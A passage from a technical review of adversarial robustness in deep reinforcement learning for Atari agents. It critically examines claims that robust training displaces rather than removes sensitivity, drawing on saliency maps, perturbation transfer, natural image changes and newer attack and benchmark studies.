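| BankHeist | 38.4 / 4.9 | 1,475 / 24 | 0.006 / 0.000 | 84.00 / 84.00 | 8.862 / 0.544 |
| RoadRunner | 33.1 / 11.3 | 1,099 / 128 | 1.235 / 0.697 | 84.00 / 84.00 | 8.861 / 8.861 |
| Pong | 49.8 / 2.0 | 2,480 / 4 | 8.862 / 8.566 | 84.00 / 84.00 | 8.862 / 8.862 |

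The KMAP ratio falls in every game, most sharply in Pong. This is evidence that the pattern of sensitivity changes, but the ratio would also fall if robust training only removed sensitivity. If training stops most single pixels from changing the action, their values drop to zero, and the few nonzero values left dominate the map. To show that training has created new sensitivity, Korkmaz would need to find pixels whose values rose. The ratio isn't enough to identify such pixels, because it stays the same if every value in the map becomes 100 times smaller.

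The HMAP ratios are almost uninformative. For a map of 7,056 pixels, the ratio can't exceed √7,056 = 84, and the entropy can't exceed ln 7,056 ≈ 8.8616. Both reach these limits when all pixels have the same value, and most HMAPs are near the limits, so they are almost flat. They are flat because a pixel with no effect on the policy still gets an HMAP value equal to the entropy of the policy's action probabilities, which is usually well above zero. Every pixel therefore gets the same constant plus a small effect of its own. Subtracting the constant would leave the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a pixel with no effect. Korkmaz describes the HMAP results as mixed and considers KMAP the better measure.

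The robust agents in Freeway and BankHeist have low HMAP entropies even though their ratios are still close to 84, because the softmax responds to absolute differences. In BankHeist, the ratio implies that the values vary by only about 0.1% around their mean. But if the running totals are around 10,000, this is a difference of about 10, and the softmax can give one or two pixels nearly all the weight. So the low entropy doesn't mean the sensitivity is concentrated in those pixels.

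The entropy depends on the size of the values, so combining it with the ratio gives an estimate of their total, which the ratio alone does not provide. When the values are small, the entropy is below its maximum by about half their variance. The vanilla Pong map has an entropy of 8.8615, about 0.0001 below the maximum. Together with the map's ratio, this implies that its values add up to between 70 and 100 and that no pixel is above 2. The robust map's values add up to only 12 to 20, but its largest is 5 or 6. By this estimate, robust training reduced the total sensitivity to blacked-out pixels by at least two thirds but made the most sensitive pixel at least twice as sensitive.

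This supports displacement and counts against conservation, but it is only a rough estimate for one game. It assumes that both maps cover a similar number of states, that Korkmaz computed the entropy from unscaled totals, and that the two agents' Q-values are comparable. *Inaccuracy of State-Action Value Function For Non-Optimal Actions* (Korkmaz, 2021) gives some reason to doubt the last assumption.

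In that experiment, Korkmaz made agents take their second-ranked action in a growing share of states. This lowered the scores of SA-DDQN agents more than those of vanilla agents. In BankHeist, the vanilla agent's impact never rose above 0.55, even when the share of states was large. Korkmaz concluded that SA-DDQN estimates the Q-values of non-optimal actions less accurately, perhaps because its training emphasizes ranking the best action first more than estimating the values accurately.

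The experiment tests how the agents rank actions rather than the size of their Q-values. A vanilla agent may also do better because its second choice is more often a duplicate of its first, so taking it wouldn't lower the agent's performance. But if Korkmaz is right, a KMAP value, which is a difference between two Q-values, doesn't measure the same thing in both agents.

### Principal directions after robust training

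In 2024, Korkmaz used the RA-NLD algorithm to compute the principal unstable direction of SA-DDQN policies in the same four games. Korkmaz reported that the robust policies' maps were much more tightly concentrated, and that the areas of concentration had moved significantly, to coordinates "disjoint" from those of the vanilla maps. KMAP also showed greater concentration, even though it gives little weight to a switch between nearly equal actions, while RA-NLD gives the most weight to states where actions are nearly equal. This agreement makes it less likely that the concentration is an artifact of either measure.

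Korkmaz also took the Fourier transform of each principal direction. The larger entries were spread more evenly and smoothly for the robust policies than for the vanilla ones, and along the perpendicular axis.

These spectra add little to what the maps already show. The fewer pixels an image is concentrated in, the more evenly its Fourier transform spreads across frequencies, and a single bright pixel has a flat spectrum. A horizontal or vertical band in an image spreads the spectrum along the axis perpendicular to the band, so if the sensitivity moved from rows to a column, as it did in the KMAP images of RoadRunner, the spectrum would turn by 90 degrees.

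In the 2021 results, the robust agents' smallest perturbations were concentrated at low frequencies, but in the 2024 results, robust agents' principal directions have broader spectra. Both results can be correct, because each perturbation comes from a single state where the attack succeeded, while the principal direction combines gradients from all visited states. If both are, it is too simple to say that robust training moves sensitivity to low frequencies.

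Korkmaz based the claim that the directions are disjoint on the images alone. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that researchers have used saliency maps of deep reinforcement learning agents mainly for exploration and have rarely analyzed them systematically or quantitatively. Images that share no bright areas can still overlap in the many faint pixels, and comparing them by eye doesn't show how much overlap to expect by chance. The maps of robustly trained agents may also look more concentrated only because they contain less of the leakage from other images that Shah and colleagues found in ordinary classifiers' gradients.

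The principal direction can also move when the network's underlying gradients stay the same. Suppose an agent faces two equally common kinds of state. The vector d has the same length in both, but it points along u in the first kind and along a perpendicular direction w in the second. If the action gaps are 0.2 in the first kind and 1 in the second, the squared gradients at temperature 1 are 0.203‖d‖² and 0.072‖d‖², so the principal direction is u. If robust training widens the first gap to 2 and changes nothing else, the first squared gradient falls to 0.014‖d‖², and the principal direction becomes w.

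The policy in this example has become safer in half its states and has no new sensitivity, yet a map of its principal direction would show entirely different pixels. This could easily happen in practice, because SA-DDQN's penalty acts on these gaps. Plotting the average of d dᵀ, which doesn't depend on gap size, would show whether the directions had moved.

### Larger jumps in the gradient

Korkmaz also recorded the length of the gradient ∇J at every visited state for vanilla and SA-DDQN policies in RoadRunner, Pong and Freeway. In RoadRunner and Freeway, this length varied much more from state to state for the robust policy than for the vanilla one. Korkmaz interpreted this as a sign that robust training causes "higher jumps in sensitivity" and extreme instability. Korkmaz reported no such difference for Pong and didn't discuss that result. The comparison didn't include BankHeist.

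Korkmaz labels the plotted values "standardized gradients" without giving a formula, and the plot's caption uses the squared length. The meaning of the jumps depends on how Korkmaz standardised these values:

- If each policy's values were shifted and scaled by its own mean and standard deviation, both would have a variance of 1, so neither could have a higher variance than the other.
- If they were divided by the policy's own mean, the plot would show relative variation and nothing about which policy is more sensitive.
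- If both policies shared the same mean and standard deviation, a higher jump would mean a longer gradient.

Gradient lengths would be directly comparable only on the shared scale, and even then, large jumps wouldn't show that a policy is less stable. For example, policies A and B each have two actions and a temperature of 1, and d is the same in every state. Policy A has an action gap of 0.5 in every state. Policy B has a gap of 5 in nine states out of ten and 0.5 in the tenth. The squared length of the gradient is ‖d‖² / (1 + e^g)², where g is the gap. The last column uses d from the earlier worked example, with 7,056 entries of size 0.01.

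| Policy and states | Gap | Squared gradient, as a multiple of ‖d‖² | Relative to the policy's mean | Change per pixel needed to flip the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, all states | 0.5 | 0.143 | 1 | 1.8 grey levels |
| B, nine in ten | 5 | 0.000045 | 0.003 | 18 grey levels |
| B, one in ten | 0.5 | 0.143 | 10 | 1.8 grey levels |

Policy B's squared gradient jumps to ten times its mean, while Policy A's never changes. But B is no more sensitive than A in any state, and in nine states out of ten an attacker needs a perturbation ten times as large to change B's action as to change A's. Plotting unstandardised values wouldn't remove the problem, because B's variance would still be higher than A's, which is zero. The maximum squared gradient is the same for both policies, and the mean is about ten times lower for B.

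A robust policy would look like B if training had made most decisions safe and left a few unchanged. This is plausible in RoadRunner, where Zhang and colleagues could certify only 47.5% of SA-DQN's decisions. But in Freeway, they certified every decision in the tested runs. If Korkmaz's Freeway policy were similar, even its highest jumps would have occurred at states where no perturbation within 1/255 could change the action. The jumps might still come from steeper Q-values in some states. Plotting the action gap and the length of d separately, or plotting the estimated margin itself, would distinguish the two explanations.

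RADIAL would make the jumps even harder to interpret, because its penalty gives little weight to near-ties. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2020) justifies this by arguing that switching between equally good actions does no harm. With the same d and a temperature of 1, the squared gradient at a tie is about 5,600 times as large as at a gap of 5. A RADIAL policy could therefore show very large jumps in states where changing the action does no harm.

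### Whether total sensitivity stays the same

Korkmaz's main measures can't test conservation because they leave out the overall scale of the sensitivity. The principal direction always has length 1, and the feature correlation quotient and the KMAP ratio stay the same if all sensitivity shrinks by the same factor. Standardising the gradients can remove the scale too.

Attacks on robust agents are a better test, as long as the attacker computes new perturbations for each agent and so finds the unstable directions even if they have moved. If robust training had only redistributed a fixed amount of sensitivity, without making decisions harder to change, these attacks should do roughly as much damage to robust agents as to vanilla ones. At 1/255, they lower the scores of robust agents far less.

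*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* provides independent support. It used a stronger attack, which learns which changes of action do the most damage, against SA-DQN and RADIAL agents trained by the methods' developers. In RoadRunner and BankHeist, these agents were much harder to attack than vanilla ones. The paper suggests that a small perturbation often can't change the decision because the agent chooses from a fixed set of actions. Vanilla agents choose from the same actions, so this alone can't explain why robust agents are harder to attack.

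A failed attack may have missed a harmful direction, but the certificates for Zhang and colleagues' Pong and Freeway runs rule out any such direction within the perturbation budget of 1/255. Sensitivity is therefore not conserved if it means how easily a perturbation within that budget can change the agent's actions.

How much sensitivity remains depends on the training method. The next table gives RoadRunner scores under the gradient attack for agents that Li and colleagues trained at 1/255, including two whose training used only a search for harmful images.

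| Training | No attack | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 41,492 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SA-DQN, search | 33,380 | 20,482 | 0 | 0 |
| CAR-DQN, search | 49,700 | 43,286 | 25,740 | 2,574 |
| RADIAL, bounds | 46,224 | 45,990 | 42,162 | 23,248 |

The SA-DQN agent trained by search lost all its protection when the attacker used three grey levels, while the RADIAL agent kept most of its score. Results for SA-DDQN may therefore not apply to robust training in general.

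A weaker form of conservation remains possible, in which the total steepness of the Q-values stays the same and training protects decisions only by widening the action gaps. Attack scores and certificates cannot rule this out, because both depend on the ratio of gap to slope.

Some methods limit the slope, meaning how fast the policy's output changes with its input. Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024), in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, built networks that satisfy a Lipschitz bound L by design, so changing the input by r in l2 norm changes the output by at most L · r. This limit applies in every direction, so training can't reduce the slope in one direction and raise it above L in another. In a pendulum task and in Atari Pong, policies with smaller bounds were more robust to disturbances, random noise and targeted attacks.

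If a network outputs a score for each action, the difference between two scores changes by at most √2 · L · r. The l2 margin is therefore at least g / (√2 · L), where g is the gap between the top two scores. A smaller bound alone doesn't guarantee a wider margin, since dividing all scores by ten also divides both g and L by ten and leaves every decision unchanged. But Barbara and colleagues observed greater robustness, so the smaller bounds did more than rescale the outputs.

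A policy's remaining instability may still be harmful even if its total sensitivity has fallen. The fragmented decision map of Kos and Song's retrained Pong agent suggests that a policy can be much harder to attack along a given direction and still have many decision boundaries nearby.

### The missing controls

The most direct measure of displacement would be the quotient between a vanilla policy and a robust one, which Korkmaz doesn't report. The existing method would work, because both policies' principal directions are images of the same size. One would evaluate the quadratic form of the vanilla policy's matrix M at the robust policy's direction, then divide by M's largest eigenvalue. Reversing the roles would show how much of the robust policy's peak sensitivity the vanilla direction captures. In the earlier example, where the principal direction moved from u to w, the quotient for the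 vanilla policy is 0.072 / 0.203, or about 0.36, even though u and w are perpendicular.

Vanilla networks trained from different random initial weights might also differ in their principal directions, so even a low quotient between the vanilla and robust policies would need to be compared with the quotient between such networks. Korkmaz reports only the quotient between two runs of the same network, so we can't tell how much of the difference between the vanilla and robust maps comes from the training method.

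The closest existing evidence is mixed. Huang and colleagues noted that policies for the same task could differ considerably in the features they extract, depending on their starting weights and training. But perturbations transferred between their separately trained policies, so these policies must share some harmful directions. They need not share a principal direction, because a perturbation can transfer through any direction to which both policies are sensitive.

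A fair comparison could start with one finished vanilla agent and continue training two copies of it for the same number of steps, one with the robust penalty and one without. Li and colleagues trained their robust agents from a shared vanilla agent, so only the vanilla copy would need additional training. An experimenter would then compute the gradients of all three agents on the same recorded screens, so that differences in play couldn't affect the result, and repeat the experiment with several original agents.

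If the vanilla copy had a quotient of 0.8 with the original and the robust copy had only 0.1, the robust penalty would be the likely cause of the displacement. If both had a quotient of 0.1, additional training alone would explain it. Measuring the action gaps and the average squared length of d would also test whether the total slope had changed.

Only Korkmaz appears to have published principal unstable directions for robust Atari policies. Those maps and spectra are all for SA-DDQN, so the experiment would also need RADIAL and CAR-DQN agents. These methods treat near-ties differently from SA-DDQN, so comparing all three would show whether the concentrated maps are typical of robust training or specific to SA-DDQN's penalty.

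## Old perturbations and natural image changes against robustly trained policies

A simpler test of displacement, which doesn't use principal directions, is to take a perturbation that harms a vanilla policy and add it unchanged to the screens of a robust one. If robust training had moved every unstable direction, the perturbation should do no more harm than random noise.

In 2022, Korkmaz ran this test on SA-DDQN policies in three games. Each perturbation came from a single state in a vanilla policy's run, and Korkmaz added it to every image the robust policy received. The table gives the mean impact over ten episodes and its standard error.

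| Robust policy's game | Gaussian noise | Vanilla direction, same game | Vanilla direction, other game |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadRunner | 0.023 ± 0.058 | 0.397 ± 0.024 | 0.546 ± 0.014 |
| Pong | 0.019 ± 0.007 | 1.000 ± 0.000 | 0.659 ± 0.069 |
| BankHeist | 0.061 ± 0.012 | 0.758 ± 0.042 | 0.241 ± 0.009 |

The old perturbations did far more harm than noise did in all three games. Korkmaz concluded that robust and vanilla policies share the "exact same" high-sensitivity directions, but two years later described the unstable directions of SA-DDQN policies as "disjoint" from those of vanilla policies.

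The transfer results don't support the word "exact". In RoadRunner, a direction from CrazyClimber did more harm to the robust policy than one from RoadRunner. If the robust policy had kept the vanilla policy's directions, the RoadRunner direction should have done more harm. The robust RoadRunner policy may also have gained some protection. Its impact was 0.397, compared with 0.961 when Korkmaz added a vanilla elastic-net direction to vanilla play. In BankHeist, the corresponding figures are almost equal, at 0.758 and 0.764. These comparisons assume that Korkmaz used the elastic-net method for the robust policies too.

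### The length of the step

SA-DDQN's training covers changes of at most 1/255 per pixel, so the size of the old perturbations matters. Korkmaz does not report their l2 length and requires only that Gaussian noise of the same length do little harm.

This condition allows very long steps. In the earlier worked example, noise of ten grey levels per pixel typically shifts the action gap by about 0.03, far less than the 0.2 needed to change the action. This noise has an l2 length of about 3.3, ten times the length of a one-grey-level change to every pixel of a single frame.

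Even a step of the shorter length, 0.33, can change some pixels by more than 1/255, or one grey level. An elastic-net perturbation of that length, spread equally over only 100 pixels, would change each by 8.4 grey levels.

The Pong result is further evidence that the steps exceeded the budget. Zhang and colleagues, and later Li and colleagues, certified every decision of their SA-DQN agents in the Pong runs they tested. If Korkmaz's policy was similar, no perturbation within 1/255 could have made it lose all its points. The transfer results therefore probably reflect sensitivity to perturbations larger than the training budget.

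### Shared and disjoint directions

Taken literally, the two conclusions contradict each other. Weaker versions of both can be true, because a direction can do great harm even if the policy is more sensitive to another one.

Suppose a robust policy has two actions, with a gap of 0.2 and the same gradient difference d in every state. Let u be the vanilla policy's principal direction and w a direction perpendicular to it. If d has a component of 0.1 along u and 0.3 along w, then:

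- The robust policy's principal direction lies within 19 degrees of w, so its map looks very different from the vanilla one.
- The direction u captures 0.1² / (0.1² + 0.3²), or 10%, of the robust policy's peak sensitivity.
- A step of length 2 along u still closes the gap and brings the policy to its decision boundary.
- A random step of the same length typically shifts the gap by less than 0.01.

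With a slightly longer step, u would count as an unstable direction of both policies under the 2022 test, but the policies would seem to have little in common based on the 2024 maps. A step of 0.33 along u would shift the gap by only 0.033, so the robust policy would be safe from this direction at the smaller length.

The 2022 paper compares directions that each come from one state, whereas the 2024 paper compares maps that combine the gradients of all visited states.

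A better transfer test would clip each old perturbation to 1/255 per pixel, then raise that limit in steps and record the impact on both policies. The control would be a copy of the perturbation with its values shuffled among the pixels. If the robust policy withstood the perturbation at 1/255 but failed at 5/255, training would have reduced the policy's sensitivity to the old direction without eliminating it.

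### Natural changes and perceptual distance

Old perturbations still require a trained network for the game. In 2023 Korkmaz tested image changes that need no knowledge of any policy:

- Brightness and contrast replace each pixel value s with αs + β.
- Median blur replaces each pixel with the median of a small square around it.
- Rotation turns the image by a few degrees, and shifting moves it by one or two pixels.
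- A perspective transform moves the corners of the image, by at most three pixels in these tests.
- Compression artefacts come from discarding fine detail, as in a JPEG file.

Korkmaz measured how visible each change was with LPIPS, a distance based on the internal activations of an image-recognition network. The network processes the original and the altered image. At each of several layers, the method normalises the activations y and y′, multiplies each channel by a fixed weight w, and averages the squared difference over the H × W positions:

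distance = Σ over layers of [ 1/(H·W) · Σ over positions of ‖w · (y − y′)‖² ]

The distance measures only how much pixel differences change the network's activations, which tends to agree with people's judgements of similarity. A distance of zero means the activations are identical.

In five games, the natural changes lowered vanilla policies' scores about as much as Carlini and Wagner perturbations did, and sometimes more. The natural changes also had a smaller perceptual distance in 27 of the 30 comparisons. In Pong, for example, the perspective transform had a distance of 0.014 and an impact of 0.996, while the Carlini and Wagner perturbations had a distance of 0.613 and an impact of 0.995.

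This ranking depends heavily on the attack. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured the same kind of distance in Freeway for gradient attacks with a fixed budget.

| Change in Freeway | Perceptual distance |
|---|---|
| Gradient attack, 1/255 | 0.0018 |
| Rotation by 1 degree | 0.0351 |
| Brightness and contrast | 0.0455 |
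| Shift by one pixel | 0.0741 |
| Gradient attack, 15/255 | 0.1669 |
| Blur | 0.3535 |

By this measure, even the mildest natural change is about 20 times as far from the original as a perturbation within SA-DQN's training budget. Natural changes can therefore be less visible than a strong attack, but are more visible than the attacks robust training targets.

Some of Korkmaz's settings would also be easy to notice. In Pong, α was 1.7 and β was 40, so a black pixel rises to 40 and a pixel at 100 rises to 210. Sun and colleagues note that people can easily see the larger rotations and shifts, such as a three-degree rotation in Pong.

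### Impacts too close to the ceiling

Korkmaz then applied the same changes to SA-DDQN and RADIAL policies. Each impact cell gives the values for SA-DDQN, RADIAL and vanilla training, in that order.

| Change | BankHeist setting | BankHeist impacts | Pong setting | Pong impacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | α = 1.2, β = 40 | 0.881 / 0.959 / 0.971 | α = 1.7, β = 40 | 1.000 / 1.000 / 0.996 |
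| Compression | – | 0.960 / 1.000 / 0.984 | – | 1.000 / 1.000 / 0.962 |
| Perspective | 1 pixel | 1.000 / 1.000 / 1.000 | 3 pixels | 0.992 / 1.000 / 0.996 |
| Blur | 5 × 5 square | 0.003 / 0.985 / 0.983 | 3 × 3 square | 0.805 / 0.901 / 1.000 |
| Rotation | 1.4 degrees | 1.000 / 0.992 / 1.000 | 3 degrees | 1.000 / 1.000 / 0.990 |
| Shift | 1 and 1 pixels | 1.000 / 1.000 / 0.989 | 2 and 1 pixels | 1.000 / 1.000 / 1.000 |

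Nearly all the impacts are above 0.95, which means the agent has lost almost all of its performance. Robust training therefore gives little protection from these changes, but the impacts can't be used to rank the policies. If the test uses a large rotation, an agent that fails at a slight rotation and one that fails only at the large one both have an impact of 1.

In the exceptions, robust policies did better than vanilla ones. Four of the 24 results for robust policies are below 0.95, and all four are lower than the vanilla result for the same change. The clearest is blur in BankHeist, where the vanilla policy lost nearly all its points and the SA-DDQN policy lost almost none. This fits the low-frequency spectra from 2021, because a policy that relies less on fine detail should lose less when blur removes it. But the RADIAL policy lost as much as the vanilla one, so the benefit doesn't extend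 to robust training in general.

The choice of settings limits the test further. Korkmaz reused the strengths from the experiments on vanilla policies, where they had already caused near-total losses in these two games. A robust policy could therefore match or outperform the vanilla policy, but could hardly do noticeably worse.

### Brightness shifts of 3 to 20 grey levels

The case against robust training therefore depends on experiments in which Korkmaz varied the strength of each change. *Adversarial Training Blocks Generalization in Neural Policies*, a 2021 workshop paper, reports experiments of this kind on rotation, contrast, compression and brightness. Vanilla policies were more robust than SA-DDQN to all four. The main example in Korkmaz's 2023 paper is brightness, where values of β from 3.1 to 20 ruined the robust policy but had a negligible effect on the vanilla one.

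Settings such as β = 40 and β = −275 make sense only if pixel values run from 0 to 255. If the sweep uses the same scale, the harmful shifts change every pixel by about 3 to 20 grey levels, which is 3 to 20 times the training budget. A shift of one grey level would be within the budget, and SA-DDQN's certificates would cover it.

Other tests of SA-DQN are partly consistent with this result. An attacker with a budget of 5/255 can brighten the whole screen by four grey levels (β = 4), so the worst attack at that budget must harm a given policy at least as much as that brightening does. In Pong, Li and colleagues' SA-DQN agent fell to −19.6 at 5/255, so a collapse at β = 4 is plausible. In BankHeist, the lowest score they found was still 1,030. A collapse there would mean that their attacks missed a very simple perturbation, or that Korkmaz's policy was less robust than theirs.

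A policy can become harder to attack while becoming more sensitive to brightening. In the linear case, adding β grey levels to every pixel shifts the gap by β/255 times the sum of the entries of d. Positive and negative entries cancel in this sum, but not under a worst-case attack. The table compares the policy from the earlier worked example with a second policy with the same gap of 0.2.

| Entries of d | Worst-case change that flips the action | Uniform brightening that flips it |
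|---|---|---|
| 7,056 entries of size 0.01 with random signs | 0.72 grey levels | about 61 grey levels |
| 7,056 entries of 0.002, all with the same sign | 3.6 grey levels | 3.6 grey levels |

The second policy withstands worst-case perturbations five times as large, but a brightness shift of four grey levels changes its action and not the first policy's. Korkmaz similarly proposes that training against high-frequency perturbations makes a policy more vulnerable in other frequency bands. Yin and colleagues' results for image classifiers are consistent with this. Summing the entries of d for real vanilla and robust policies would directly test this exchange reading of relocation.

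### An independent repetition

Sun and colleagues applied four of Korkmaz's image changes to a plain DQN agent and an SA-DQN agent. They also tested DMBP, a defence that reconstructs the true screen from recent observations before the agent acts. DMBP uses a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in several steps. The table gives game scores.

| Change | Pong: DQN / SA-DQN / DMBP | Freeway: DQN / SA-DQN / DMBP |
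|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | −21 / 11 / 20 | 23 / 25 / 27.2 |
| Blur | −21 / −20 / 20 | 18 / 27 / 33.2 |
| Rotation by 1 degree | −20 / −18 / 14.6 | 26.6 / 21 / 27.6 |
| Shift by one pixel | −21 / −21 / 17.8 | 26 / 24 / 27.2 |

SA-DQN scored higher than DQN in five of the eight cases, lower in two and the same in one. The largest difference was under brightness and contrast changes in Pong, where SA-DQN still won and DQN lost every point. This is evidence against a general rule that robust training makes agents more fragile to brightness, but it doesn't refute the sweep, because the result depends on the values of α and β.

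One of SA-DQN's two losses, in Freeway, may also reflect its lower clean score. If that score was about 30, as in Zhang and colleagues' tests, the one-pixel shift lowered it by 20%. The same shift lowered the DQN agent's clean score of 34.1 by 24%.

The repetition was small, with only one agent of each kind. All but one of the standard deviations for DQN and SA-DQN are zero, so the repeated runs were probably identical and each score may in effect come from a single episode.

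### Whether the budget is the right promise

Defenders of robust training can reply that it is only meant to protect against perturbations within its budget. A certificate for 1/255 covers neither a rotated screen nor one that is 20 grey levels brighter, so a failure on such a screen does not contradict it. Wang and Liu (2025) make a similar point in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, arguing that earlier methods are poorly suited to an attacker who rearranges objects because they assumed a different kind of attacker.

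Korkmaz answers that the budget was supposed to represent changes people can't see. If people hardly notice a slight rotation but the budget excludes it, the budget is a poor substitute for human perception.

A larger l-infinity budget would not protect a policy against small movements in the image. When a bright ball on a dark background moves by one pixel, the pixels at its edges may change by more than 100 grey levels. A budget that allows this also allows an attacker to erase the ball or draw another elsewhere, and no policy could play well against such an attacker. Protection against small movements therefore needs a separate set of permitted changes, such as all rotations up to two degrees.

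The reply is a convincing defence of the certificates, and it explains why a robust policy might do no better than a vanilla one outside the budget. But it doesn't explain why the robust policy would do worse, as in the brightness sweep. If that result holds in more games and for other training methods, the worse performance is a real drawback of robust training, even though no certificate is wrong.

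This drop in performance may be avoidable. Sun and colleagues trained DMBP's diffusion model further on randomly rotated and shifted screens. In Pong, the defended agent then scored 20 under a three-degree rotation and 18.8 under a shift of two pixels along one axis and one along the other.

### Screens that show a different situation

Most natural image changes leave the situation in the game recognisable. Sun and colleagues developed an attack, SHIFT, that changes the situation itself, for example by moving the ball in Pong. It generates each false screen as follows:

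1. A diffusion model trained on ordinary play generates a plausible next screen from the last four screens and actions.
2. At each denoising step, the attack adjusts the image so that the agent will choose an action with a low Q-value in the true state.
3. A second network, trained to reproduce ordinary screens, pulls the image back towards something the game could display.

One version, SHIFT-O, starts from the true history and alters details of the current screen. Another, SHIFT-I, continues an imaginary game from the false screens the agent has already seen. The next table gives scores under SHIFT-O, first when it attacked every step and then when it attacked a quarter of the steps, chosen for a large gap between the highest and lowest Q-values.

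| Training | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | −21.0 / −20.8 | 1.2 / 19.6 | 0 / 50 | 0 / 160 |
| SA-DQN | −21.0 / −20.8 | 19.4 / 27.6 | 3 / 80 | 480 / 2,820 |
| WocaR-DQN | −21.0 / −21.0 | 20.2 / 26.8 | 6 / 66 | 120 / 1,080 |
| CAR-DQN | −20.8 / −20.0 | 10.2 / 20.8 | 12 / 24 | 1,100 / 920 |

Without attack, the vanilla agent scored 21 in Pong, 34.1 in Freeway, 680 in BankHeist and 13,500 in RoadRunner. Robust training preserved a useful share of the score only in Freeway. An agent that always moves up will complete some Freeway crossings regardless of what it sees, so part of the remaining score may not come from reading the screen correctly.

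These failures are not evidence of unstable directions. If a false screen shows the ball near the top when it is near the bottom, a perfect player who trusts the screen will also move the wrong way. Li and colleagues' theory excludes this case because it assumes a perturbation leaves the best action unchanged. An agent can resist only by using other information, such as earlier screens, to work out that the current one is false.

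SHIFT also exposes a weakness in perceptual distance. In Freeway, SHIFT-O's false screens had an average distance of only 0.0008 from the true ones, less than half that of a gradient attack at 1/255. Removing one car changes a small part of the image, so it barely affects a distance averaged over all positions, but it can change which action is safe. Replacing the pixel budget with a perceptual one would therefore allow some changes that alter the correct decision.

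### Changes to the game itself

Altering the game instead of the screen image puts the agent in an unfamiliar situation that it still observes accurately. Wang and Liu studied such changes in Overcooked, a cooking game in which one network controls two cooks. Before each game, they added up to three items, such as an onion on a counter or onions in a pot. They chose the items at random or with an attack that used the policy's gradients to estimate which items would disturb the policy most.

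They compared RADIAL agents, trained at budgets that rose to 1/255, with ordinary PPO agents, which got extra training to keep the comparison fair. They also trained agents on varied starting arrangements. The table gives average scores in three of the six kitchens.

| Kitchen | Condition | Ordinary training | RADIAL | Varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | No change | 341.8 | 273.6 | 311.7 |
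| Coordination Ring | Chosen items | 36.8 | 103.1 | 221.1 |
| Double Rings | No change | 325.2 | 204.6 | 304.1 |
| Double Rings | Chosen items | 39.4 | 15.1 | 153.7 |
| Double Counters | No change | 304.7 | 218.4 | 330.8 |
| Double Counters | Chosen items | 9.3 | 53.3 | 88.4 |

RADIAL scored higher than ordinary training against chosen items in five of the six kitchens, although the difference in one of the five was within the error. Robust training thus gave some protection against a change it had not covered, but its scores without any change were 20% to 45% lower than those of ordinary training. Training on varied starts gave much more protection and lowered these scores less.

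The comparison with Atari is loose, because these agents receive a grid with 26 numbers for each cell instead of an image. If an onion appears and changes one of those numbers from 0 to 1, the change is 255 times RADIAL's perturbation budget, so any benefit from the training must be a side effect.

For Atari, the broadest test is HackAtari, a collection of more than 224 altered versions of over 33 games. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, made them by overwriting values in the console's memory while the game runs. Some versions recolour objects and others make the game easier:

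- In Freeway, all the cars stand still, so crossing the road is trivial.
- In Pong, the opponent stops moving while the ball travels towards the agent.
- In Space Invaders, the protective shields move by one or three pixels, which people often don't notice.

Blüml and colleagues tested agents trained with several standard algorithms, including DQN, PPO and IMPALA, which collects experience on many machines at once. They also had more than 120 people practise a game, play it for 15 minutes and then play one altered version. People improved in 13 of the 15 games. IMPALA, the most resilient of the standard image-based agents, lost more than half its performance in 10 of them, and the others lost more.

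The Pong version tests for the visible shortcut mentioned earlier, in which an agent watches the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. Earlier work cited by Blüml and colleagues found that agents rely on the opponent's position and play worse when the opponent is hidden or moves differently. A certificate at 1/255 can't detect this reliance.

Agents with no robust training already fail when a game changes in ways that people handle easily, so a robust agent's failure on Korkmaz's rotated or brighter screens may have nothing to do with its robust training. Blüml and colleagues did not test SA-DQN, RADIAL or CAR-DQN. Testing these agents and a vanilla one on the recoloured games and the shifted shields, at several strengths, would show whether robust training makes agents more fragile.

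Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive a list of objects and their positions instead of raw pixels. Recolouring hardly affected these agents, but most changes to the rules or to the behaviour of objects still caused large losses.
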